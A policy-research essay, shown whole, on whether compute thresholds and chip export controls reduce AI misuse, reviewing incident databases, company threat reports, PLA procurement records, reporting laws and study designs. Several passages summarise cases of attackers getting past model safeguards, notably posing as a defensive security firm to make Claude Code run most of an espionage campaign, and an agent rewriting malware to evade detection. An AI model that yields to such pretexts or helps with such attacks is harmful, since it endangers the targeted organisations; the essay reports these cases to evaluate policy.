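*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews other routes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, such as fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its components or enlarging it. Another of these routes needs no extra training, because a developer or user instead spends more computation when running the model, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari suggests that a model used this way might need only 10^24 FLOP of training for an ability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass.

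Experiments support the general point, though not that exact trade. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than usual on seven sets of tests. Scores rose substantially on cybersecurity and difficult mathematics, but less on some other tests. At large budgets, newer models scored higher than older ones and solved harder tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

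Running a model that much costs little compared with training one. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model did not get as far. A fraudster or small criminal group could afford many such runs, so neither the training threshold nor the price of running the model would do much to stop them.

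McFadyen and colleagues told the models in the cyber tests whether they had succeeded, which helps a model decide when to keep trying. A hacker would often know whether an attack had worked, but someone trying to design a pathogen might wait weeks to find out. Extra computation may therefore help some kinds of misuse much more than others.

### The harm that the proxy replaced

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American officials chose compute thresholds without ever settling on a testable definition of the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent. In their view, computing power was easy to count, so it gradually became the objective instead of a rough sign of danger. Without an agreed harm to test against, they say, officials could relax the rules by citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. They interpret the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule and the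 approval of H200 sales as examples of this.

This explains why the official aims are so hard to evaluate, but it may overstate what a definition would have achieved. An administration that wanted to sell chips could have accepted a precise definition of the harm and still judged the risk worth taking. The definition would at least have made that risk clearer.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that weapons can use far smaller models than the thresholds cover. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The chip controls do not target Ukraine, but an army they do target could use similar models. Gupta and Reddie also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. The dataset is stronger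 evidence of intent than of a working weapon. They identify both false negatives and false positives as problems but do not count either.

They propose defining weaponization by intended use or demonstrated ability to cause harm, regardless of the amount of computation. Independent testers would measure tasks such as finding unknown software flaws, designing toxic molecules and recognising military targets. If a dangerous task could be done on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately. That last step would be difficult because, as Puri's results show, ordinary businesses and researchers use similar chips. Even if better tests showed that a small model was dangerous, regulators might have no practical way to keep chips from its users.

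Their definition is also broad. It includes systems that create "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", and it can apply to a model based on its capabilities, regardless of what its developer intended. The strongest general-purpose models might all qualify, so a capability test would have false positives too.

Sara Hooker had earlier criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what users can do with a model after training. If the relationship keeps changing, a regulator would have to keep checking whether training compute still predicts danger, as well as updating the threshold.

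Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that same year, but only as a first filter to select models for closer review. Belfield gives two practical reasons for this approach. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but the model's abilities often become clear only afterwards, when someone may already have stolen or released it. A high threshold also spares small developers, because only a few companies do the largest training runs.

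The defence works better for false positives than for false negatives. If a regulator examines GPT-4 and finds no serious danger, the review wastes some time and money. A dangerous model below the threshold goes unexamined unless another rule covers it or someone tests it voluntarily. In the example of 200 models, even a perfect review of the 30 flagged ones would leave three dangerous models undetected.

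McFadyen and colleagues' results imply that review can miss dangerous models too, because a tester with a small token budget could clear a model that a well-funded attacker could make dangerous by using more tokens. Thresholds also depend on companies reporting their training compute honestly. In the earlier paper on hardware, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on these reports, with no independent technical way to verify them.

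A compute threshold may still be useful as an initial filter for finding the first model with a new dangerous ability, since frontier developers usually train their models with a great deal of compute. Even if it missed most later models, it could give defenders early notice of about four to seven months, based on how far open models currently lag in AISI's cyber tests. A researcher could test this use by listing the first model to reach each dangerous ability and checking how many exceeded the threshold at the time. For The Last Ones, Anthropic would have to disclose how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview.

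## Records of actual misuse

Records of what people have done with AI models are closer to the outcome the rules are meant to change than simulations and laboratory tests, which estimate what people could do. Most of these records come from journalists, AI companies, police forces and Chinese procurement offices, none of whom set out to evaluate compute rules. The records often leave out which model someone used and whose chips it ran on.

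### Incident databases

A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Anyone can submit a news article or other published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where an AI system led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated news. They also classify each article separately, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. The OECD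 does not independently verify what the articles report.

By the OECD's own count, the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier, an increase of about 28 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives two daily averages, around 10 and around 30, and only the second is close to this rate.

Much of the difference between 233 a year and 28 a day comes from what each database counts. The newest entry in the OECD monitor that December was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices. A prediction like this can count as a hazard, and a self-driving car accident or a copyright violation can count as an incident. None of these is misuse, so an evaluator would have to remove them before looking for a trend.

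Both databases also depend on what the press covers. A faked video of a politician may lead to hundreds of articles, while a ransom that a company pays quietly leads to none. Grouping articles by event only partly corrects for heavy coverage. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events, so a scandal that returns to the news every few months could be counted several times.

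The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to get more media attention. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the same data, found that the number of incidents was rising but their rate per AI-related event was stable. Neither result measures how dangerous AI is to use, because both compare incidents with the amount of AI news. If newspapers printed twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, incidents would make up a smaller share of the news even if the number of victims stayed the same. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries, so comparisons over long periods are unreliable.

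### Threat reports by AI companies

An AI company learns of misuse when its automated filters or investigators flag something suspicious in an account. It may then ban the account, and it publishes a small selection of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, cyber attacks, biological misuse and conventional weapons. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

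The cases are often detailed enough to show what the model contributed. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Suspected affiliates of a criminal collective called ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a check on the paying customer's identity would have found a legitimate business.

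Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, and that case involved distillation. It points out that Mythos has safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. These may well have prevented misuse, but there would also be few cases if few people used the models, and Anthropic did not publish usage figures with the cases.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also published by Anthropic, analyses a larger sample: 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

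Guru and colleagues gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. The share of actors scoring medium or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues designed the score so that someone who had built working malware would stand out even if nobody had seen it in use. That is sensible for a security team deciding whom to investigate, but it means the score measures concern more than harm, since an actor can score highly without having harmed anyone.

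The rise from 33 to 56 per cent may also reflect which accounts entered the sample. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They argue that attackers became more dangerous, citing evidence that more of them were working inside networks. They also say the number of attackers is growing, but a selected group of banned accounts cannot establish that.

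A rate would be more informative than a count:

recorded misuse rate = recorded misusers ÷ all users

Suppose a company records 1,000 misusers among 100 million users one year, and 1,500 among 200 million the next. The count rises by half, but the rate falls from 10 per million users to 7.5. If the company also doubled the share of misusers it detected, the true rate fell by more than 60 per cent. Queries might be a better denominator for some purposes, because one criminal running many AI agents can do more damage than hundreds of criminals asking occasional questions.

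The companies' figures are also hard to combine. OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network may include any number of accounts. Different companies may also report on the same operation, so adding up their cases could count it twice. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later identified it as one used by the Russian group in Anthropic's own report.

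The largest gap in these records is misuse of open-weight models. A company can search for misuse on its own servers, but it normally can't see what people do with a model they download and run themselves. Puri expects attackers to use such models more often because the models are monitored less and have weaker safeguards. If half of a company's misusers switched to a downloaded model after a crackdown, its recorded misuse would fall by half without any reduction in harm.

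Investigators can sometimes identify an open model from evidence in the attack. In 2025, Ukrainian and Google analysts found that malware from a Russian military hacking group used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands. The malware contacted Qwen through an online service, so its code identified the model. A hacker who ran Qwen privately to write the malware beforehand might have left no such evidence.

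### Police and fraud statistics

A fraud enters police statistics if the victim notices and reports it. The victim of a fraudulent email usually doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone which model. Puri notes that accounts of such attacks rarely specify which models were involved.

He names generative AI as a key driver of the $2.9 billion in business email fraud losses that the FBI reported for 2023. But that total includes every reported case, whether or not the criminals used AI. The FBI's totals for 2022 and 2024 were both a little over $2.7 billion, so losses changed little while AI tools spread quickly. This could mean that AI made little difference, or that it helped criminals while better payment checks and email filters held losses down.

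Security companies often publish more dramatic numbers. Puri also cites SlashNext, which reported a 1,265 per cent rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT appeared early in that period, but the timing does not show how much of the rise it caused. SlashNext sold protection against phishing, and its count depended on which emails its systems examined. In a survey by the antivirus company McAfee, a quarter of American adults said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. One scam could produce 21 positive answers if the victim had told 20 friends.

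Unlike the other records, fraud statistics measure harm in money, so they could reveal a large change in total losses. Connecting such a change to compute rules would at least require police to record whether the criminals used AI and, where possible, which model.

### Chinese military procurement

Military use is easier to connect to chips because armies have to buy equipment, and some of their requests are public. A unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may publish a request describing what it needs when it wants to attract commercial suppliers. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024.

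Researchers identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset. The requests cover systems for finding ships and submarines, helping commanders choose targets, producing deepfakes and controlling more than 80 airborne craft at once. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than finished weapons.

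Probasco and colleagues' figure of 9,000 includes goods that support AI, such as data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so it is not a count of military AI systems. In the cyber section, they could not be sure that every system used AI. They also could not see classified purchases or tell whether suppliers delivered anything that worked. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check how the requests were categorized.

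*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later article by McFaul and Bresnick, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Many of the requests also required Chinese technology. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Another unit wanted 10 million hours of supercomputer processing from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that greater access to American chips would probably strengthen Chinese military AI, but say they cannot determine the scale of such use from their documents.

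Sixteen chips are a tiny order by commercial standards, but the laboratory did not plan to train a frontier model. The larger model it named has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. Sixteen would be enough to run several copies or adapt the model to military data. This weakens Nvidia's argument, reported in Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, that a few dozen second-hand chips would not power advanced military AI. We can't tell from the requests whether such small projects add much to China's military power.

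*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, military units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or A800. The United States did not restrict the A100 until 2022 or the A800 until 2023, so the total includes requests for chips that suppliers could lawfully sell at the time.

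The requests show continued demand, but The Wire China notes that the records do not indicate whether controlled chips reached the military. Requests alone are therefore too weak to support Costello's claim that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. A CSET study from before the 2022 controls also showed demand, identifying 97 AI chips in public PLA purchase records, nearly all of them American designs.

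Contract awards are better evidence than requests because they name a supplier. At least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked bodies on the Entity List, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). The average contract was worth about $250,000. Not every contract included Nvidia products, and an award doesn't prove delivery.

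Researchers count requests for particular models in the same way. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents containing requests for tools based on DeepSeek over six months. The two counts may differ because the researchers had different documents. A later fall in either count could mean that the PLA had lost interest in DeepSeek, or only that it was publishing fewer documents.

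### A coding scheme for compute rules

Researchers could make these records more useful by asking the same four questions about every incident:

1. Who acted, and how strong is the evidence?
2. Which model did they use, and were its weights open?
3. Where did the model run, and who controlled the chips?
4. Could any compute rule in force at the time have prevented or weakened the act?

To answer the fourth question, a coder must first find something the actor needed that the rule restricted, such as a chip or a highly capable model, and then ask whether the actor had an easy substitute. If a criminal could have used an unrestricted model equally well, denying him the restricted one would probably not have prevented the crime.

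The date matters because the rules change often. Renting chips abroad in 2025 may have been lawful, while the same contract in December 2026 might need a licence. Coders also have to keep "unknown" as a separate answer. Suppose they examine 100 incidents and find that a rule could have prevented 12 and could not have prevented 48, but they cannot tell for the other 40. The preventable share is then between 12 and 52 per cent. If the coders dropped the unknown cases, they would report 20 per cent, which would be right only if those cases resembled the rest.

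The table applies the scheme to four contrasting cases.

| Case | Who acted | Model | Where it ran | Compute rule on the causal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Claude, closed | Hosted service | No chip control; possibly a training threshold |
| DeepNude and its copies, since 2019 | App makers and their users | Small image model | Ordinary computers | None |
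| Cyber training system, 2025 | PLA unit in Anhui province | DeepSeek, open-weight | Unknown | Chip controls, when DeepSeek trained the model |
| H200 purchase, 2026 | Military-linked university | Unknown | Presumably at the university | Entity List licence requirement |

### Espionage through a hosted American model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and calls GTG-1002. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

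The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, connected to ordinary open-source software for testing network security. They overcame Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing defensive tests. According to Paul, Weiss' summary of Anthropic's findings, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as many medium-risk actors. They attributed its danger to how it linked these techniques together.

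Chip controls could not have stopped this misuse because the group used Claude through a hosted service and did not need to buy or rent advanced chips. The later rule on remote access covers companies that obtain very large amounts of computing capacity, far more than an ordinary account with an AI service provides.

A training-compute threshold could have helped only indirectly, by leading to better safeguards that might have slowed the attackers. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the model, but a frontier model of that period probably exceeded the EU's threshold. The EU's duties to assess and reduce risk began six weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign, though developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic ended the attackers' access by monitoring its own customers, which was not a result of chip controls or the size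 of the training run.

### Fake nude images from a small model

DeepNude was an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nude images. Puri traces it to a variant of pix2pix, a small image model that ran on ordinary hardware, and says copies of the app still contribute to sexual extortion.

No compute rule restricted this model or its use against victims. Its training compute was far below every threshold, and its users needed no restricted chip. The app also appeared three years before the first AI-chip controls, so even a rule covering such models from 2022 would have left existing copies in circulation. Measures other than compute rules might reduce the harm, such as laws against making or sharing these images, or action by the platforms that spread them.

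### DeepSeek in a military cyber system

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui published a notice for a cyber range, a simulated network in which people practise attack and defence. McFaul and Bresnick report that the range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice is evidence of preparation and of demand for an open-weight model in offensive cyber work, but it does not establish that the unit received the system or attacked anyone with it.

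Chip controls could have affected this case when DeepSeek trained its V3 model, long before the military purchase. If the 2022 rule had covered the H800s used for training, the company might have produced a weaker model, or a similar one later. After DeepSeek published the weights, restricting further chip sales could no longer keep the model out of military use, but it could still limit how many copies the PLA could run.

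A training-compute threshold would have done little. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the European limit by most estimates, and a Chinese unit running downloaded weights is outside European jurisdiction anyway. A coder would therefore record chip controls as relevant, but with considerable doubt about whether stricter controls would have changed the result, because the notice did not require DeepSeek alone and the PLA could have asked for another open model.

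### A university that bought restricted chips

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001 and does not normally license sales of controlled technology to it. In October 2026 the university bought two Nvidia H200 chips for about $123,000 from a little-known Chinese supplier, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

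This record is stronger evidence than a request because it names the buyer, supplier and price, and Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil the order. If every seller had obeyed the export control, the university would probably not have obtained the chips. It is still unclear how the supplier got them. They may have been smuggled, or they may have entered China lawfully after the January policy change and then reached a buyer who was not allowed to have them.

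The link to misuse is much weaker, because the chips were for the university's management school. Its cybersecurity school had a more obvious military connection. In January, the cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, for adapting and training AI models. Even those 16 chips total about 250,000 TPP, roughly 2 per cent of the level at which a supplier would need a licence to rent capacity in a foreign data centre to a Chinese company. The records do not give the servers' location.

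Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found similar purchases or rentals at other universities. Several of these universities had close links to defence, but others may have wanted the chips for civilian research. A count of these records would measure compliance with the Entity List fairly directly, but it would measure military harm only if researchers could find out how the universities used the chips.

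These cases show why it is difficult to evaluate the rules using incidents. The export control applied most directly to the university purchase, where nobody has identified any harm, and no compute rule could have done much to help DeepNude's victims. Because the four cases were chosen deliberately, they cannot show how common either situation is. A random sample of incidents would be better, but it would still omit private use of open-weight models.

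### New duties to report incidents

Legal duties to report incidents could make records of misuse less dependent on newspapers and voluntary disclosures. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models above its threshold to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents.

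The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most fraud and ordinary hacking would not qualify. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also includes some cases in which people are hurt after someone steals or alters a model's weights or after developers lose control of a model, as well as cases in which a model deceives its developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk.

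The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Readers may therefore learn that a few incidents occurred but not which models were involved. They would need that information, among other facts, to use the coding scheme.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's act, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish an annual report. Outsiders will probably see totals and general findings more often than details of cases.

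Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's, but the act has strict confidentiality rules and does not require the AI Office to publish the reports.

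GTG-1002 might have qualified in the EU if the stolen information had led to a serious breach of fundamental rights there. It would probably not have qualified in California, because Anthropic reported no deaths or damage on the required scale. DeepNude's model was too small to fall under any of the three laws. The duties would not have covered either of the Chinese military cases. The new reports may improve the evidence on rare disasters involving the largest models, but they will probably add little about everyday fraud, private use of open-weight models or military use of restricted chips.

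## Designs that could link a rule to a change in misuse

Even complete incident reports would give an evaluator little more than counts of misuse before and after a rule. The rule's effect will be distinguishable from ordinary variation only if it is large or there are many incidents. Before collecting any data, a researcher can estimate how large the effect must be and how many incidents are needed.

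### How much of a rule's effect reaches misuse

A simple formula combines the losses between a chip control and the harm it is meant to prevent:

proportional fall in misuse = d × a × (1 − s)

Here d is the share of misuse that depends on controlled computing power, a is the share of that computing power the rule denies to misusers, and s is the share of the loss they make up with substitutes, such as smuggled chips or more efficient software.

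Suppose a tenth of misuse depends on controlled computing power. If a rule cuts off half of the misusers' supply and they replace 60 per cent of what they lose, misuse falls by only 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4).

Misuse can never fall by more than d, however strict the rule. For fraud and propaganda, Puri's simulations on old chips suggest that d is close to zero. For a military laboratory that trains its own large models, d might be 0.8, and the same rule would then reduce misuse by 16 per cent. An average over all incidents of misuse would hide this difference, because frauds greatly outnumber military projects.

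The formula assumes that misuse falls in proportion to the computing power lost, but it may fall by less or more. A laboratory that loses half its chips may cancel its least important work and keep its most dangerous project. But if a project needs 1,000 chips at once, losing 100 may end it. d also falls over time, as better software lets uncontrolled hardware do what once required controlled chips.

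Nobody has measured d, a or s well. If a researcher knew only that d was between 0.05 and 0.3, a between 0.2 and 0.7, and s between 0.3 and 0.9, the fall could be anywhere from 0.1 to 15 per cent.

### How long a count would take

Incidents vary by chance from year to year, so two attacks one year and one the next are no evidence that a rule worked. Researchers usually design a study to meet two standards. It should have at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change, up or down, when nothing has changed. It should also have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of the size they are looking for. If incidents happen independently of one another, the time this takes is roughly:

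years needed on each side of the rule = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly numbers of incidents before and after the rule. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power.

If a rule halves attacks from two a year to one, a researcher needs 7.85 × 3 ÷ 1, or about 23.5, years of data before the rule and the same again after it. The expected counts are about 47 attacks in the first period and 24 in the second. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about the square root of their total, or 8.4 attacks in this case. The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times that, just enough to meet both standards.

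The 2 per cent fall from the earlier example, from 200 incidents a year to 196, is much harder to detect. It would take about 194 years of data before the rule and the same after it (7.85 × 396 ÷ 16). The table gives the time needed for other cases.

| Incidents a year before the rule | Misuse halves | Misuse falls by a fifth | Misuse falls by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 years | 177 years | 19,400 years |
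| 200 | 3 months | 21 months | 194 years |
| 20,000 | 1 day | 6 days | 2 years |

The number of frauds a year is certainly above the 20,000 in the bottom row, but with that many incidents, changes in detection are a bigger problem than chance. If police improved their detection rate from 10 to 10.2 per cent, the extra recorded cases would cancel out a 2 per cent fall in fraud. No existing record of misuse is steady enough to rule out such a small change in detection. Compute rules also probably have the least effect on fraud. The kinds of misuse that depend most on advanced chips are mostly rare or secret, so they fall in the upper rows or outside the table.

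The calculation is also optimistic. If incidents came in batches of ten, perhaps because one gang used the same tool on ten victims, the 194 years would become about 1,940. Adding a comparison group, as difference-in-differences requires, would roughly double the time, because chance affects that group's count too. Other influences on the number of incidents would surely change over such a long period.

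A finding of no significant change in a two-year study of rare attacks is almost uninformative, because the result would probably be the same whether the rule had prevented half the attacks or none.

### Five countries and their neighbours

In a natural experiment, a policy affects some places and not others for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome, so a researcher can compare them almost as if the policy had been assigned at random. The remote-access rule of November 2026 looks promising because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but not to many other countries. A researcher could compare chip imports, missing chips and rental prices in both groups of countries before and after the rule.

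Finding similar countries would be difficult. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which exports already needed licences before the rule added five more. The United Arab Emirates, another trading hub, got special terms in July 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally approves licences for exports there. Many of the remaining countries are close American allies or have few large data centres.

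BIS also chose the five because it saw a high risk of diversion there. If it acted after an unusually bad year, diversion might have fallen the next year anyway, because extreme years are usually followed by more typical ones. Several years of earlier data would help show whether this had happened, but reliable figures on diversion do not go back that far.

Smugglers can also move their routes to the comparison countries, which makes the rule look more effective than it is. Suppose diversion through the five countries falls from 100,000 chips to 60,000 while diversion through the comparison countries rises from 50,000 to 80,000. The standard comparison would add the fall of 40,000 to the rise of 30,000 and estimate that the rule prevented the diversion of 70,000 chips, even though the total fell by only 10,000.

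Bias could also hide a real effect if governments in the comparison group tighten their own checks, which would narrow the difference between the groups. They have a reason to do so because the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and Commerce has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, as The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips, so any improvement there may have a local cause.

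A comparison within the five countries would avoid some of these problems. A Malaysian data centre needs a licence for its chips, but one with an American parent company does not if the exporter reports the shipment. According to Katten, each report is due on the first business day of the following month. BIS could combine these reports with its licence records to follow both groups every month. However, the reports began with the rule, so they contain no earlier figures. The two groups probably also have different customers, and a Chinese firm refused by one may rent from the other.

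The rental limit of 12 million TPP allows another test. If many data centres provided 11.9 million and hardly any provided 12.1 million, that would be good evidence that they were adjusting to the rule. It would also suggest that some customers were splitting orders between unconnected sites, which would keep each site under the limit without reducing the total they rented.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but chips already in transit had 30 days to arrive, and data centres already serving restricted customers had 90 days to get a licence. An evaluator should probably leave out the 90 days up to 17 February 2027. The period before the rule isn't a uniform baseline either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026. BIS may revise the rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027, a date given by Morrison Foerster.

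None of these comparisons would measure misuse. If a Chinese military contractor rents chips in Malaysia to plan a cyber attack on Taiwan, the harm occurs in Taiwan, so there is no reason to expect misuse to fall in Malaysia or harm to be greater in countries without the licence requirement. The comparison could help estimate a and s, but a researcher would still need to estimate d from other evidence.

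### The AI Diffusion Rule as a placebo

A placebo test applies a study's method to something that should have had no effect. If the method still shows an effect, that result probably reflects some other change. The AI Diffusion Rule seems well suited to this test because it "has never been enforced", according to the November 2026 rule.

A researcher could test a method by treating the Diffusion Rule as if it had taken effect on 15 May 2025, its original compliance deadline, and comparing countries that would have faced quotas with the 18 partners that would not. If the comparison indicated that the unenforced quotas had reduced chip imports by 20 per cent, a similar result for the November 2026 rule would deserve little trust.

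But BIS had published the rule four months before that deadline, so companies had time to react. A buyer who expected a quota in May had good reason to order early. Imports might then rise in March and April and fall in June, even though the quota never took effect. The fall would look like an effect of the rule, and in a sense it would be, because the announcement caused it. The United States also restricted Nvidia's H20 that April, which may have changed where suppliers sent their chips.

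Leaving out January to August 2025 would remove most of the early buying, and comparing yearly totals would let the rise and fall cancel out. But the test would then cover a less closely matched period, and other events would have more time to affect the two groups.

A different placebo uses harms that chip controls could hardly affect, such as fake nude images made by small models on ordinary computers. If a study found that the November 2026 rule had reduced these harms as much as it reduced advanced cyber attacks, the likely explanation would be a change in reporting or policing. This test would also be useful after future rules, since it does not require another rule that nobody enforced.

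### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models rather than to chips. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

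The dates are clear. Anthropic released the models on 9 June and shut them down after receiving the order on the evening of 12 June. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records.

They leave about three days of use before the order and nearly 19 days without the model. By the same standards, detecting a halving of misuse over such short periods would take about 11 recorded incidents a day, or more than 4,000 a year. Anthropic's later threat report covered a selection of notable cases up to August, and only one involved misuse of its most capable models.

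There is also no comparison group. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. If Americans had kept access, a researcher could in principle have compared the two groups.

Comparing misuse in June with misuse in July would not help much either. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique that prompted the order in more than 99 per cent of cases. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. A change in misuse that summer could have come from the suspension, the filter or the limits on OpenAI's model.

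The episode is more useful as evidence on substitutes. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. For that task, s would be close to 1, and removing Fable 5 would have prevented almost no misuse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, which does not apply to harder attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

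American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* interprets the order as a sign that export controls are expanding to cover AI systems themselves. A future order would make a better experiment if the company could block only some users, keep its filters unchanged, and record whether blocked users sent the same requests to its remaining models.

### Measuring the links one at a time

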